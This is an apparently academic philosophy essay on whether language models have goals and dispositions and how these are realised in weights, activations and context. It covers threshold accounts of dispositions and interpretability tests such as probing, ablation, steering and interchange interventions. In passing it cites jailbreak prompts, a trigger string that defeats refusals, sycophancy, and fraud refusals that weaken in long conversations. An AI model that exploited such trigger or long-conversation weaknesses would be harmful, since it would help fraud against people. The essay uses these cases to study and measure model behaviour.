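Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability. A slight change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They offer two replies that deserve more work. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to beat you at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs.

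These replies put the goal in different places. A goal that lasts through every session has to depend on the weights, while one that exists only in the chess session also depends on the prompt. The replies also lead to different predictions. If every model has the goal of pleasing its user, a hint about what the user prefers should generally raise agreement. In Parikh's experiment one such hint did, but adding "right?" to the question lowered agreement on average. A defender could say that "right?" signals a wish for an honest check. That might be true, but if defenders explain every contrary result with a new guess about what users want, the hypothesis that models aim to please them no longer predicts anything.

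Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists will find the matter easier to settle than interpretationists will, because researchers can inspect every internal state of a model and will learn more about what those states do. The same instability could still be a problem, because an inner state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another is hard to count as a desire.

### Weights, activations and a sentence in a file

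A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Philosophers call this a standing or dispositional belief, as opposed to an occurrent thought, which is active at a given moment. Chalmers extends the distinction to desires and other attitudes, and suggests that a neural network would encode standing attitudes in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations. Goldstein and Levinstein divide representations between weights and activations in the same way.

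The weights are a natural place for a standing goal because they outlast each run and are the same in every copy, so an unaltered copy keeps whatever standing goals the original had. It is harder to tell whether a goal survives further training. A good test is whether some part of the retrained weights still fills the goal's role, so that the model would pursue the same target across a similar range of prompts and would change its methods when they stopped working. The weights need not stay numerically the same, since reordering a network's units changes its list of weights without changing what it computes. If the model pursued the target only after one particular phrase, its weights would contain at most a tendency to adopt that goal when given the phrase.

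Grace Helton has argued that nobody has a belief unless they can change it in response to strong counter-evidence, but a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model's activations do respond to evidence in the prompt, so the model could have occurrent beliefs even if it had no standing ones. Helton's argument seems to apply less to goals, because we don't usually expect evidence to change what people basically want. But if the weights realise a standing goal, a prompt can't remove it, only outweigh it until the conversation ends.

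An occurrent goal would be a state of the activations that is steering the output now. The network computes new activations for each token, so a goal can't persist as a fixed set of activations. It could persist as a series of states with the same content and effect on the output, each depending on earlier ones through the attention heads or the text already written. The series might have gaps. For example, while a coding agent writes a closing bracket, its activations may contain no trace of the program's purpose. If the purpose becomes active again a few tokens later, something other than the activations at the bracket must have preserved it.

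In the Smallville agent, a sentence in a file preserved the goal of having a party. Deleting the sentence would have removed the goal without changing the network's weights, but a network that couldn't follow instructions would not have produced a party from the sentence. The realiser of this goal therefore seems to include both the weights and the text, which the surrounding program brings together. This fits Gillett's idea that the properties of several parts can together give a whole its powers, though it is awkward for anyone who expects a realiser to be a state of the network alone.

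On this view, the same goal persists as long as the sentence, or later text derived from it, keeps guiding the agent's plans. If the programmers replaced the language model between one day and the next, and the new model used the file in the same way, the agent would still be planning its party.

### The doctor's successor

To most users, talking to a chatbot seems like talking to a character, the person-like figure that the model presents, rather than to a set of weights and a transcript. The character may have a name and remember what the user said. If anything in a chatbot wants to please the user, the character is an obvious candidate.

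The philosopher Jonathan Birch denied in 2025 that such a character persists through a conversation as a being with a mind. Each step is a separate processing event, and a company may handle one step in Vancouver and the next in Virginia. Large models may also send different inputs through different sub-networks. In Birch's view, only the transcript continues. He compares this to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor at every appointment. Nobody would accept a doctor's promise that, because he will leave his successor a full transcript, the patient will in effect have the same doctor each time.

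*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, by Keeling and Street (2026), rejects the comparison. Two doctors differ in their memories and dispositions, whereas two running copies of one model are functional duplicates. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, it would be much less odd to say that the patient's relationship continued. Keeling and Street also think Birch is wrong about where the character is. On their view, it emerges in the exchange between the user and one or more models, as each side predicts the other, and isn't inside any model.

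Birch's other argument is that the activations at one step largely don't determine those at the next, though he grants that each running copy could reconstruct suitable beliefs and desires from the conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum essay, replies that only the choice of token is random. A man might give eating a pizza a 50% chance and going for a walk a 10% chance, let a lottery decide, and go for the walk. His earlier state would still explain what he did.

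The way a language model computes supports this reply. The activations at a token depend only on the weights and the text up to that token. Suppose the model in Vancouver has formed an aim it hasn't yet put into words. When the user writes again, the copy in Virginia receives the whole conversation and recomputes the activations for every earlier token. Apart from tiny rounding differences, these will be the same as before, including any that represent the unspoken aim. A doctor who reads a colleague's transcript doesn't recreate the colleague's brain states in this way. But if the company switches to a different model between messages, the new model may compute something else from the same words, and Birch's analogy then fits much better.

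Keeling and Street allow for a switch of that kind as long as the new model can represent the character's psychology and continue it faithfully. They mention the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn. A character can also persist while its personality changes gradually, as a person does while growing up. But if a prompt designed to break a model's restrictions causes an immediate and radical change, it may be right to say that one character has replaced another. In that case, the first character's goals have not persisted, even though the weights have.

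Keeling and Street rely on Dennett's idea of a real pattern to show that the character has a mind at all. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every detail. They contrast chatbot characters with Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two people who each imagined Wilson's personality would have no reason to agree about it, because the ball's behaviour could never prove either of them wrong. A chatbot's character responds, so two users who predict that it will refuse a request can both find out they were wrong.

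A harder comparison is with two people playing Dungeons & Dragons. Their characters, a ruthless queen and a subservient bard, are predictable in the same way, but Keeling and Street don't think the characters have minds, because the players' beliefs and desires already explain everything the characters do. One could likewise say that the model is the player and the character only its role. Keeling and Street answer that no single model is responsible, since many copies may take part. But they also claim that many copies can sustain one character, and it isn't clear why many copies couldn't sustain one player too. Their other answer is better. They cite early evidence that, outside conversations between a user and an assistant, chatbot models behave much like models without the later training and show no unified psychology of their own. If that holds up, there is no player whose desires could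 explain the character's.

The argument also depends on interpretationism, which Keeling and Street assume for the sake of argument. A representationalist could agree that users predict the character best by giving it goals and still ask whether any inner state represents those goals. Researchers have found directions in activation space that correspond to particular characters, and these are candidates. Keeling and Street say that characters which the weights make possible are only *potential* minds, and become actual when a conversation brings out their dispositions. A dispositionalist might find this odd, because a glass in a cupboard is already fragile before anything strikes it. Similarly, if desires are purely dispositions, it is unclear why a character should have them only once a conversation brings them out.

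Chalmers takes a middle position. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists Chalmers's candidates for what a user talks to: the model, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of the model, and a thread that links successive pieces of processing. In the abstract of *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. Elsewhere he compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains one cart although many computers around the world maintain it. He gives it only "quasi-desires", so we can say it persists without deciding whether it has a mind. This seems a sensible starting point for questions about realisation. We would then look for whatever keeps the pattern of behaviour going through the thread, which will usually be the weights and the accumulated text together.

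### A thermostat connected to a pump

These candidates all lie inside the system or in its text, but a goal's content may also depend on what lies outside it. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat has a goal in an extended sense, such as the temperature being 70 degrees. Suppose an engineer disconnects a thermostat's control unit from the thermometer and heater, and connects it to a pressure gauge and a pump that send and receive the same electrical signals. Nothing inside the unit has changed, yet it now seems to aim at a certain pressure instead of a temperature.

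Externalism is the view that what a state is about depends partly on things outside the system that has it. Causal theories of representation are one source of support for this view. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, these theories hold that a state represents what it is causally connected to in the right way, which is why a photograph of one identical twin represents her and not her sister. A desire can represent what it causes, so a desire to eat ice cream represents eating ice cream because the desire tends to cause that action. Other theories require that the state was shaped to do its job by something like natural selection, perhaps including training. On such a theory, a network that acquired the same weights as a trained network by chance might have no goals.

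Suppose two copies of a language model control the heating in two buildings, one in Oslo and the other in Lima. Both are instructed to keep the room at 20 degrees, and both receive the same sensor readings. Their activations will match, but they control different rooms. We could say they share a goal under a general description, "keep the room I am connected to at 20 degrees". This works for the rooms but not for the thermostat, whose goal changed from one kind of quantity to another.

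If externalism is right, an internal state can realise a goal with a particular content only together with the right connections to the world. The copies share a disposition to produce certain outputs from certain inputs, but two systems could share that disposition while aiming at different things. This could affect tests in which a model works in a simulated company. Suppose the model sets out to delete some files, and its activations are just what they would be in a real office. On a simple causal theory, its goal concerns the simulated files, since those are the ones it affects. On Dennis Stampe's theory, the goal's content depends instead on what the state would be connected to under optimal conditions, which he explained in terms of an organism's normal functioning. For a language model that has spent much of its training in simulations, it isn't obvious which conditions are normal.

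## How strong a tendency must be: threshold accounts

Stalnaker defines desire in terms of what people are inclined to do, but he doesn't say how strong the inclination must be. The same question comes up whenever we attribute a tendency to a language model. If the hints in Parikh's experiment had shifted agreement by only one point, we might hesitate to call the models sycophantic at all.

Threshold accounts set a level that some graded quantity must reach. The quantity might be how often a system behaves in the relevant way, how much input a single unit needs to become active, or how well an internal state fits a functional role. These quantities are easy to confuse, and a threshold for one doesn't imply a threshold for another. For example, behaviour can change gradually in a network of many units with sharp cut-offs, or abruptly in one whose units all respond smoothly.

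### Many conditionals instead of one

The simple conditional definition of fragility wrongly implies that a glass packed in foam is not fragile. One reply is to describe the trigger more precisely, for example as a fall of one metre through air onto a surface of a certain hardness. Manley and Wasserman (2008) argued in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* that conditional definitions fail even when tailored to deal with foam and similar interference.

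*On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (Vetter 2011) recounts one of their examples, a sturdy concrete block with an "Achilles' heel". The block withstands heavy blows but shatters if it lands on one particular corner at the right angle and with the right force. If the precise conditional happens to describe that fall, the block counts as fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass could survive only the fall that the conditional describes. A chatbot that declines every dangerous request except those containing one odd string of characters is like the glass. It still seems disposed to decline.

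A single conditional also cannot express degrees, because it is either true or false of an object. But one glass can be more fragile than another, and one model more sycophantic than another.

Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, uses a dilemma to show that the variety of triggers causes further trouble. Suppose we define fragile things as those that would break if hit with a hammer. This may pick out the right things, but by this definition a glass that shattered when a soprano sang to it would not have shown its fragility. Suppose instead we say they would break if "stressed", where stress includes blows, falls, singing and changes of temperature. Then the conditional is false of a fragile vase that survives a move to a colder room. Even "struck" covers blows of very different force. Vetter concludes that almost every ordinary disposition needs many conditionals, and often infinitely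 many.

Manley and Wasserman therefore link each disposition to a large set of specific triggering cases. On their account, a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M in some suitable proportion of C-cases. We can write this as a measure and a cut-off. Let C be the set of triggering cases and let M be the set of those cases in which the thing would respond in the relevant way. Let μ assign a weight to each set of cases, with a total weight of 1 for C. Then

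the thing has the disposition if and only if μ(M) ≥ t

where t is the cut-off. The context of the conversation sets t, which is why an aircraft engineer can call a part fragile that would count as sturdy in a kitchen. One thing is more disposed to do M than another if its μ(M) is larger. The block isn't fragile, because the one fatal kind of fall has little weight, and the glass in foam is fragile, because most of the ways of striking a glass don't involve foam.

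### Short and long conversations

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model is disposed to decline requests for help with fraud. It tests the model in 900 short conversations and 100 long ones. The model declines in 880 of the short ones and 50 of the long ones, or 93% overall. On a threshold account with a cut-off of 90%, the model has the disposition.

Now suppose that half of all the relevant conversations are long. If the model's behaviour in each kind of conversation stays the same, the figure becomes

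0.5 × 880/900 + 0.5 × 50/100 ≈ 0.74

and the model no longer has the disposition. Its weights are the same, and so is the cut-off. The verdict changes once long conversations make up more than about 16% of the total.

Comparisons between models also depend on the weighting, even though they involve no cut-off. Call the first model A, and suppose a second model, B, declines in 90% of short conversations and 80% of long ones.

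| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Declines in short conversations | 98% | 90% |
| Declines in long conversations | 50% | 80% |
| Overall, if one in ten is long | 93% | 89% |
| Overall, if half are long | 74% | 85% |

Model A is more disposed to decline under the first weighting and less disposed under the second. Somebody who replaces cut-offs with degrees still has to choose a weighting.

The right weighting depends on what we want to know. Weighting by actual usage is sensible for predicting how many fraud requests the model will assist with next month, but bad for predicting what determined criminals will obtain, because they will soon notice that long conversations work and use only those.

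The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the weighting of cases among the main difficulties for Manley and Wasserman, who want the weights to reflect several things, including how close a case is to what actually happens. It adds that there are infinitely many triggering cases and that most of the sets we want to compare are mathematically the same size. For example, there are as many heights between zero and one metre as between zero and two metres, so counting the heights from which each glass breaks when dropped won't tell us which glass breaks in more cases.

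The problem of infinity mostly doesn't arise for language models, since they have a finite vocabulary and accept prompts of limited length. But weighting all prompts equally would still be useless. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so a model could decline every intelligible request for help with fraud and still have a figure close to zero. Even when the prompts can be counted, then, somebody has to decide which ones matter.

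### "Suitable" for what?

Vetter accepts that dispositions are a matter of proportions, but she argues that Manley and Wasserman don't apply this idea thoroughly enough. An object might have a 99% chance of breaking whenever somebody drops it. On the standard theory of conditionals, "it would break if dropped in this way" is true only if it breaks in *all* of the closest possible situations of that kind. Since it survives in a few of them, the conditional is false for every kind of fall. The proportion of cases in which the object would break is then zero, yet it is obviously fragile.

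This objection matters a great deal for language models, because the program usually samples each token from a probability distribution. On the strict reading, a model that declines a request 99 times in 100 is not one that *would* decline it, so it would lack the disposition in almost every conversation.

Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would" with "would probably". Vetter replies that this introduces a second cut-off, because we would have to decide both how probable breaking must be in a given kind of fall and how many kinds of fall must meet that standard. On one reading of the suggestion, only the object's chance of breaking matters, even if it never breaks. She prefers to make each case completely specific, including the outcome of every chance event. The object then either breaks or survives in each case, and the only cut-off needed is for the proportion of cases in which it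 breaks. For a language model, a case would be a conversation together with the results of random sampling. If we weight those results by their probabilities, the proportion of cases in which the model declines is its average probability of declining.

Vetter's version is simpler, but because it averages over conversations, it can give the same score to models that behave differently. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of declining in each conversation, while another always declines in 60% of conversations and never in the rest. Both score 60%. Yet a user who sends the first model the same request in five fresh conversations has a 92% chance of getting help at least once, whereas repeating a request that the second model declines never gets help. The "would probably" version distinguishes the two models, but its scores are misleading. If "probably" means more than half the time, the first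 model gets a perfect score because it would probably decline in every conversation. It seems better to report how the probabilities are spread over conversations than to apply two cut-offs to them.

Vetter's other main objection is that the word "suitable" tells us nothing about what disposition words have in common, and that nobody has explained what the proportion is supposed to be suitable *for*. A suitable proportion can be almost anything between none and all. A typical fragile glass might break in 70% or more of the cases in which somebody drops it. Manley and Wasserman describe a man, Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening and does so on about a third of evenings. They also allow dispositions with no particular trigger, such as being talkative, for which every situation is a relevant case. If fragility works this way, the glass is standing safely in a cupboard in most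 of the cases, and even a very fragile glass may break in fewer than 1% of them.

She proposes instead to drop the trigger from the definition of every disposition. A thing is disposed to break if it breaks in enough of all possible cases, where "enough" is always a low proportion, close to mere possibility. This gives disposition words a more uniform meaning. She admits that it leaves unclear how knowing that something is fragile helps us handle it, since we seem to rely on knowing what would make it break.

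A standard close to possibility has a more specific drawback for language models, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the program discards unlikely tokens before sampling, a model can produce any text. If mere possibility were enough, every model would be disposed both to help with fraud and to decline. Vetter avoids this result by requiring more than a negligible possibility, but she then needs a cut-off for what counts as negligible. Dropping triggers also seems a mistake here. Model A's separate figures for short and long conversations are more informative than a single figure for all conversations, and a researcher would want to explain the difference between them.

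### Six inputs out of ten

A threshold inside a network, by contrast, concerns what makes one unit respond, and context plays no part in setting it. In *Two Types of Libertarian Free Will are Realized in the Human Brain*, Tse (2020) describes a neuron as firing only when enough signals from other neurons arrive together. The strengths of its connections determine which combinations are enough, so Tse treats them as criteria that the input must meet, and calls this criterial causation. He compares it to a request to name a female politician with red hair. The answer has to meet the criteria, but either "Angela Merkel" or "Margaret Thatcher" would do.

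Consider a unit with ten inputs, each of which is on or off and counts equally, and suppose that the unit fires when at least six are on. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns of input. The number that make it fire is

210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 386

where the terms count the patterns with exactly six, seven, eight, nine and ten inputs on. Each of the 386 realises the same condition, having at least six inputs on, and each leads to the same firing. (Strictly, a pattern causes the firing that follows it and realises only the condition that the unit responds to.)

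Tse quotes the philosopher Eddy Nachmias on why the shared condition seems to be what matters causally. Suppose inputs 1 to 6 are on. If we switch off input 1 and switch on input 7, the pattern changes but the unit still fires. If we only switch off input 1, it stops. Whether the unit fires depends on how many inputs are on, so we have to change that number to control it.

Here one higher-level condition clearly has many lower-level realisers, although Polger and Shapiro would probably not count it as multiple realisation. When all the inputs count equally, two patterns with six inputs on differ only in which six are on, so they fail the relevance condition. The case would be more interesting if the inputs came from parts of the network that had different functions.

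The usual test of whether A causes B is to change A and see whether B changes. Tse points out that we must also hold fixed the criteria by which B responds, and that changing those criteria is itself an intervention, whose effects may not appear for a long time. His example is a mobile phone programmed to explode when its owner dials one particular number. Similarly, if we raise our unit's threshold from six to seven, it will behave as before on 814 of the 1,024 patterns, and a tester who never tries any of the other 210 will see no change.

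It is unclear whether such criteria are causes. In *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, the philosopher Aliya Rumana suggests that they explain how a performance is possible for an organism, whereas neural activity explains how it actually happens. This resembles Ryle's doubt about lasting states, and Kistler's reply that stable conditions also contribute to effects applies here too.

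Tse also argues that criterial causation allows for free will, and that the criteria have causal effects of their own only if physics is indeterministic. The philosopher Neil Levy objected that an undetermined event can still have only physical causes. The count of 386 would be the same in a deterministic machine, so it doesn't depend on who is right.

### Units without a sharp edge

The picture relies on firing being all or nothing. A review of Tse's 2013 book, *Neural Basis of Free Will*, quotes him as writing that the potential inside a cell "either passes the threshold for firing or it does not". Most units in today's artificial networks don't work like this, because the activation function that turns a unit's weighted sum into an output is graded.

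Suppose our unit outputs max(0, s − 5), where s is the number of inputs that are on. It still has a threshold, since it outputs zero until s reaches six. But from there it outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the 386 patterns no longer have the same effect. They fall into five groups, the largest with 210 members. If the inputs also had unequal weights, as they do in a trained network, there could be nearly as many different outputs as patterns.

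A smoother function has no sharp threshold. With an output of 1/(1 + exp(5.5 − s)), the unit gives 0.38 for five inputs and 0.62 for six. The step from five to six is the largest, but the steps on either side of it are almost as large. Calling the unit "on" above 0.5 would only be our description of it, since other units receive the output itself, 0.38 or 0.62, and nothing in the network has to treat 0.5 as special.

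A weaker version of Tse's idea may still be true. Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist who took part in the discussion in The Transmitter, says that populations of neurons respond to some differences in their input and not to others, which sorts the input patterns into equivalence classes. In a network with graded units, the later layers might respond in nearly the same way to many different activations. But researchers would have to decide how much difference in the later layers to ignore, so the threshold would be part of their description of the unit rather than a property of the unit itself.

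Language models do have one sharp threshold, which comes from the rule for choosing tokens at the final step. If the program always picks the token with the highest score, a tiny change in the scores can turn "yes" into "no". If it instead picks at random, favouring tokens with higher scores, the same change only makes "no" slightly more likely.

### When another character takes over

A state can also fit a functional role more or less closely. Real states rarely fit perfectly, and Lewis allowed that a mental term could name whatever comes nearest to filling its role, provided that it comes near enough. Some philosophers use graded standards for belief for a similar reason, and researchers who swap internal states between runs of a network get a percentage of correct predictions rather than a yes or no. If behaviour changed suddenly as a state grew stronger, the point of change might be a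 natural threshold for what counts as near enough.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, report sudden changes of roughly this kind. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements. Before each question, they gave it up to 128 others with answers that suited a particular character, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or somebody who believes life has no meaning. They then measured the probability that the model would answer the new question as that character would.

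They also steered the model by adding a multiple m of a direction to its activations. The direction was the model's average activation on one set of prompts minus its average on a contrasting set. As they increased either the number of examples or m, the probability of an in-character answer rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off.

Bigelow and colleagues explain both curves with one formula. Let p be the probability of an in-character answer and N the number of examples. Then

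log(p / (1 − p)) = a·m + b + γ·N^(1 − α)

The left-hand side is the log odds, which is zero when p is 50%. The constant b is the model's starting point, a measures the effect of steering, and γ and α describe how the examples add up, with later ones counting for less. The formula predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. It also predicted the crossover point, the number of examples at which p reaches 50%, with a correlation of 0.97. The second result is stronger evidence for the formula, because any two curves that rise from near 0% to near 100% will correlate well even if they rise at somewhat different points.

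Some invented numbers show what the formula implies. Let b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and leave out steering.

| Examples | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of an in-character answer | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The crossover comes at 16 examples, or at 9 if steering adds 1 to the log odds. Modest steering can therefore have a large effect on a model close to the crossover and hardly any on one far from it. Bigelow and colleagues describe the two sides as distinct phases separated by a boundary and suggest that predicting the boundary could help to keep models safe.

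But the formula contains no jump. The log odds pass smoothly through zero, and the paper defines the boundary as the point where p is 50%. We can't simply put the threshold where the curve is steepest, because that point depends on the scale. If we plot the probability against N^(1 − α), the curve is steepest at 50%. If we plot it against the number of examples, the largest single step in the invented case comes with the twelfth example, which raises the probability from about 34% to 37%. So the crossover seems to be a useful convention, and these results don't give us a natural threshold.

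These results don't rule out a natural threshold either. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts. If the model switched abruptly on every question, but after a different number of examples each time, the average could still be a smooth S-shaped curve. A better sign of a natural threshold would be a change inside the network at the point where the behaviour changes, such as a shift to a different set of attention heads.

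The experiment also leaves open how well the steered state fits the role of a belief. The researchers use "belief" for the probability that the model gives to a concept, such as a character, and assume that this equals the probability of an in-character answer. They therefore had no measure of the belief separate from the answers it was meant to explain. They found that the effects of examples and steering add together. We would expect this if both changed a single internal state, but also if they affected the answer by separate routes that met only at the output.

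Bigelow and colleagues obtained similar results with two other models of about the same size, though steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. When steering worked, it usually did so in only one or a few layers, and the effects of very strong steering did not follow the curve. This is decent evidence that a direction in activation space can play one part of the role, making in-character answers more likely across many contexts. It doesn't establish how many other parts of the role a state must play before we should call it a belief.

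### Is the cut-off arbitrary?

The exact threshold is arbitrary, but that doesn't make dispositions merely a matter of stipulation. There is no deep reason why a model that declines in 90% of cases should have the disposition when one that declines in 89% doesn't, just as there is no deep reason why a man with a certain number of hairs should be the last to count as bald. Still, some men are clearly bald, whoever draws the line. An arbitrary boundary does little harm if few cases fall near it. In the invented example above, the model hardly ever answers in character after three examples and nearly always does so after 39. Anybody whose cut-off lies between 10% and 90% will agree that the model lacks the disposition after three examples and has it after 39. They can disagree only about what happens in between, and there it would be more honest to report the probability.

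A cut-off can also follow from a purpose, which at least partly answers Vetter's question about what a proportion is suitable *for*. Suppose it costs the company £1 to have a person check a conversation and £20 if the model helps with fraud unnoticed. Checking is worthwhile when the model is more than 5% likely to fail, so the company should require it to decline at least 95% of the time. Model A meets this standard in short conversations but not in long ones, so the company should check only the long ones. Because it applies the cut-off to each kind of conversation separately, the company doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each kind. It would face the same problem on a smaller scale if some long conversations were much riskier than others.

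This answer may seem to create a problem for realisation. If the cut-off depends on the company's costs, a change in the price of a human check could give the model a disposition or take one away without changing anything inside the model. It is hard to see how the model's weights could realise a disposition that depends on what the company pays for checks.

The problem goes away if we say which property we mean. "Declines in at least 90% of cases, under this weighting" names one property, and "declines in at least 70%" names another. At the weighting that gives it 74%, Model A has the second property and lacks the first, however much checks cost. The costs change which of these properties the company means when it calls a model "disposed to decline". Similarly, "tall" picks out different heights for jockeys and basketball players without altering anybody's height.

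We have no reason to expect any part of the network to correspond to the 90% threshold. It makes more sense to look for whatever determines how often the model declines in each kind of conversation. Something in model A's weights and activations makes it decline 98% of the time in short conversations and only half the time in long ones, and that difference needs an explanation wherever we set the threshold.

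## Testing whether an internal state plays the causal role

Suppose a researcher suspects that an internal state in model A marks a request as fraudulent, and that this state fades or loses its effect in long conversations. She can try to read the state, remove it, add to it, or swap it between runs, roughly in order from the weakest test to the strongest.

### Reading a state

A probe takes in some of the model's activations but never the prompt. The researcher records the activations h at one layer for a few thousand requests, labels each request as fraudulent or honest, and fits a direction w and a constant b so that

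p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for the fraudulent requests and close to 0 for the honest ones. She then tries the probe on requests that she left out of the fitting. If it does well, the activations carry information that separates the two groups.

Testing the probe on long conversations could already narrow down the explanation. If it works as well there as in short ones, the information has survived, and the problem is probably in how the later layers use it. If the probe fails, the state may have faded or moved to a part of the network the probe doesn't read.

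However, the information may not be about fraud. If most of the fraudulent requests mention a bank, a probe that only detects mentions of banks will do well. The choice of labels also affects the results. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that probes on Othello-GPT performed very differently when researchers labelled the squares relative to the player whose turn it was instead of as black or white.

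A flexible probe can also compute the property itself instead of reading it from the model's internal state. The early layers usually preserve the whole prompt, so a probe able to detect fraud from the prompt alone could succeed there before the model had computed anything about fraud. Many researchers therefore prefer simple probes.

The realiser of a functional role must have the right effects as well as the right causes, but even a good result from a simple probe doesn't test the state's effects. A state that a probe can read may have no effect on the output, just as the dust on a shelf carries information about when somebody last moved the books but doesn't influence where they put them.

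### Removing and adding

Ablation removes a part's contribution to see what changes. To ablate a direction d of unit length, the researcher replaces each activation h with

h − (h · d) d

so that nothing remains along d. She can also set an attention head's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts. Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they switched off the heads that carried the user's opinion in Llama. If model A stops declining after such a change, it needed that part in order to decline.

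Removing a component can stop a behaviour even if the component has no specific role in it, just as unplugging a radio stops it playing Mozart. The failure may also be a side effect of the method. Suppose a unit's output is always between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 from it. Setting the output to zero gives a result of −10, far outside the usual range of −1 to 1, and the model could break for that reason alone. Substituting the unit's average output avoids this problem. If the behaviour survives the removal, the result is no easier to interpret, because another set of heads may be able to do the same job.

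Steering tests whether a change in activations is sufficient to produce a behaviour. The researcher adds m · d to the activations in long conversations. If model A then declines as often as it does in short ones, adding the vector is enough to restore the behaviour. But the model may ordinarily decline through a different mechanism. A direction can pass either the steering or the ablation test while failing the other, so steering isn't a strictly stronger test than ablation.

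A direction that passes both tests might still not mark fraud. If d made the model decline every request, removing it would stop the refusals and adding it would bring them back. To test what a state contributes, we need a prediction that depends on its content.

### Swapping a sum

Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first computing S = a + b and then outputting S + c. With the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. With the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the algorithm on the base input again but replace S with its source value of 9, the output changes from 6 to 12, because c is still 3.

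A network that has learned to add three numbers may or may not work this way. We can test this with an interchange intervention, in which we choose the activations we suspect carry S, copy their values from the source run into the base run, and see whether the network outputs 12.

The prediction is specific, but these inputs turn out to be a poor choice. Each source number is 3 more than the corresponding base number, so a network that first added b and c, or a and c, would also give 12. A less regular source input separates the possibilities:

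| What the copied state carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 28 |
| a + c | 12 | 26 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| The final total | 15 | 31 |
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |

The researcher studying model A could similarly copy the suspected state from a short conversation about a forged invoice into a long one in which the model had agreed to help. If the state marks fraud, the model should now decline. If she instead copies the state from an honest request into a conversation where the model was about to decline, the model should help. A general push towards declining would fail this second test.

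Interchange also has an advantage over steering, because the network computes the copied values itself for some input. However, the invoice state might never otherwise occur together with the rest of the long conversation, so a surprising result could come from the unusual combination.

### Causal abstraction

An interchange intervention checks one prediction of an algorithm, while the theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for all its predictions to hold. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define a causal model as a set of variables with a rule for each that gives its value in terms of the others. The algorithm H is one causal model, and the network L is another, whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. An intervention i on L replaces some of its rules, for example by fixing certain activations. Solve(L_i) denotes the values that all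 of L's variables take after the intervention.

We then need two maps. One, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm. H is a *constructive abstraction* of L if, in addition, the maps come from matching each variable of H with its own group of variables in L. The groups can't overlap, though some of L's variables may belong to none of them.

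Trained networks rarely divide up so neatly. Consider a network with two hidden units, where S is again a + b:

h1 = 0.8S + 0.6c

h2 = −0.6S + 0.8c

y = 1.4h1 + 0.2h2

The output y always equals S + c, but neither hidden unit carries S by itself. The hidden activations are (4.2, 0.6) for the base input (1, 2, 3) and (10.8, −0.6) for the source input (4, 5, 6). Replacing only S in the base run with its source value would give an output of 9 + 3 = 12. But copying h1 alone from the source run into the base run gives 15.24, copying h2 alone gives 5.76, and copying both gives 15.

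However, 0.8h1 − 0.6h2 equals S, and 0.6h1 + 0.8h2 equals c. We can convert the activations to these coordinates, replace S with 9, leave c at 3 and convert back. The hidden activations become (9, −3) and the output is exactly 12. The conversion is a rotation, and the procedure is called a distributed interchange intervention. In this network, the realiser of S is the activations' position along a direction that combines both units.

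Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, which is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = P(out(L_i) = out(H_ω(i)))

Here i is an interchange intervention drawn from a distribution we choose. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. We can call H an approximate abstraction of L when the score exceeds some cut-off. This is therefore another threshold account, and we again have to decide which cases count. For example, if every source number were 3 more than its base number, a network that first added b and c would score 100% for implementing an algorithm it doesn't use.

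A standard test case uses four shapes in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm and checked it exhaustively. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations with separate sources for the two comparisons. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a trained network in which researchers could not find separate groups of units for the two comparisons, but could separate the comparisons after applying a rotation.

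This comes close to what functionalists require of a realiser, because the algorithm specifies both what causes the state and what the state causes. But the match is only as informative as the role, and the role "carries a + b until the network adds c" specifies very little.

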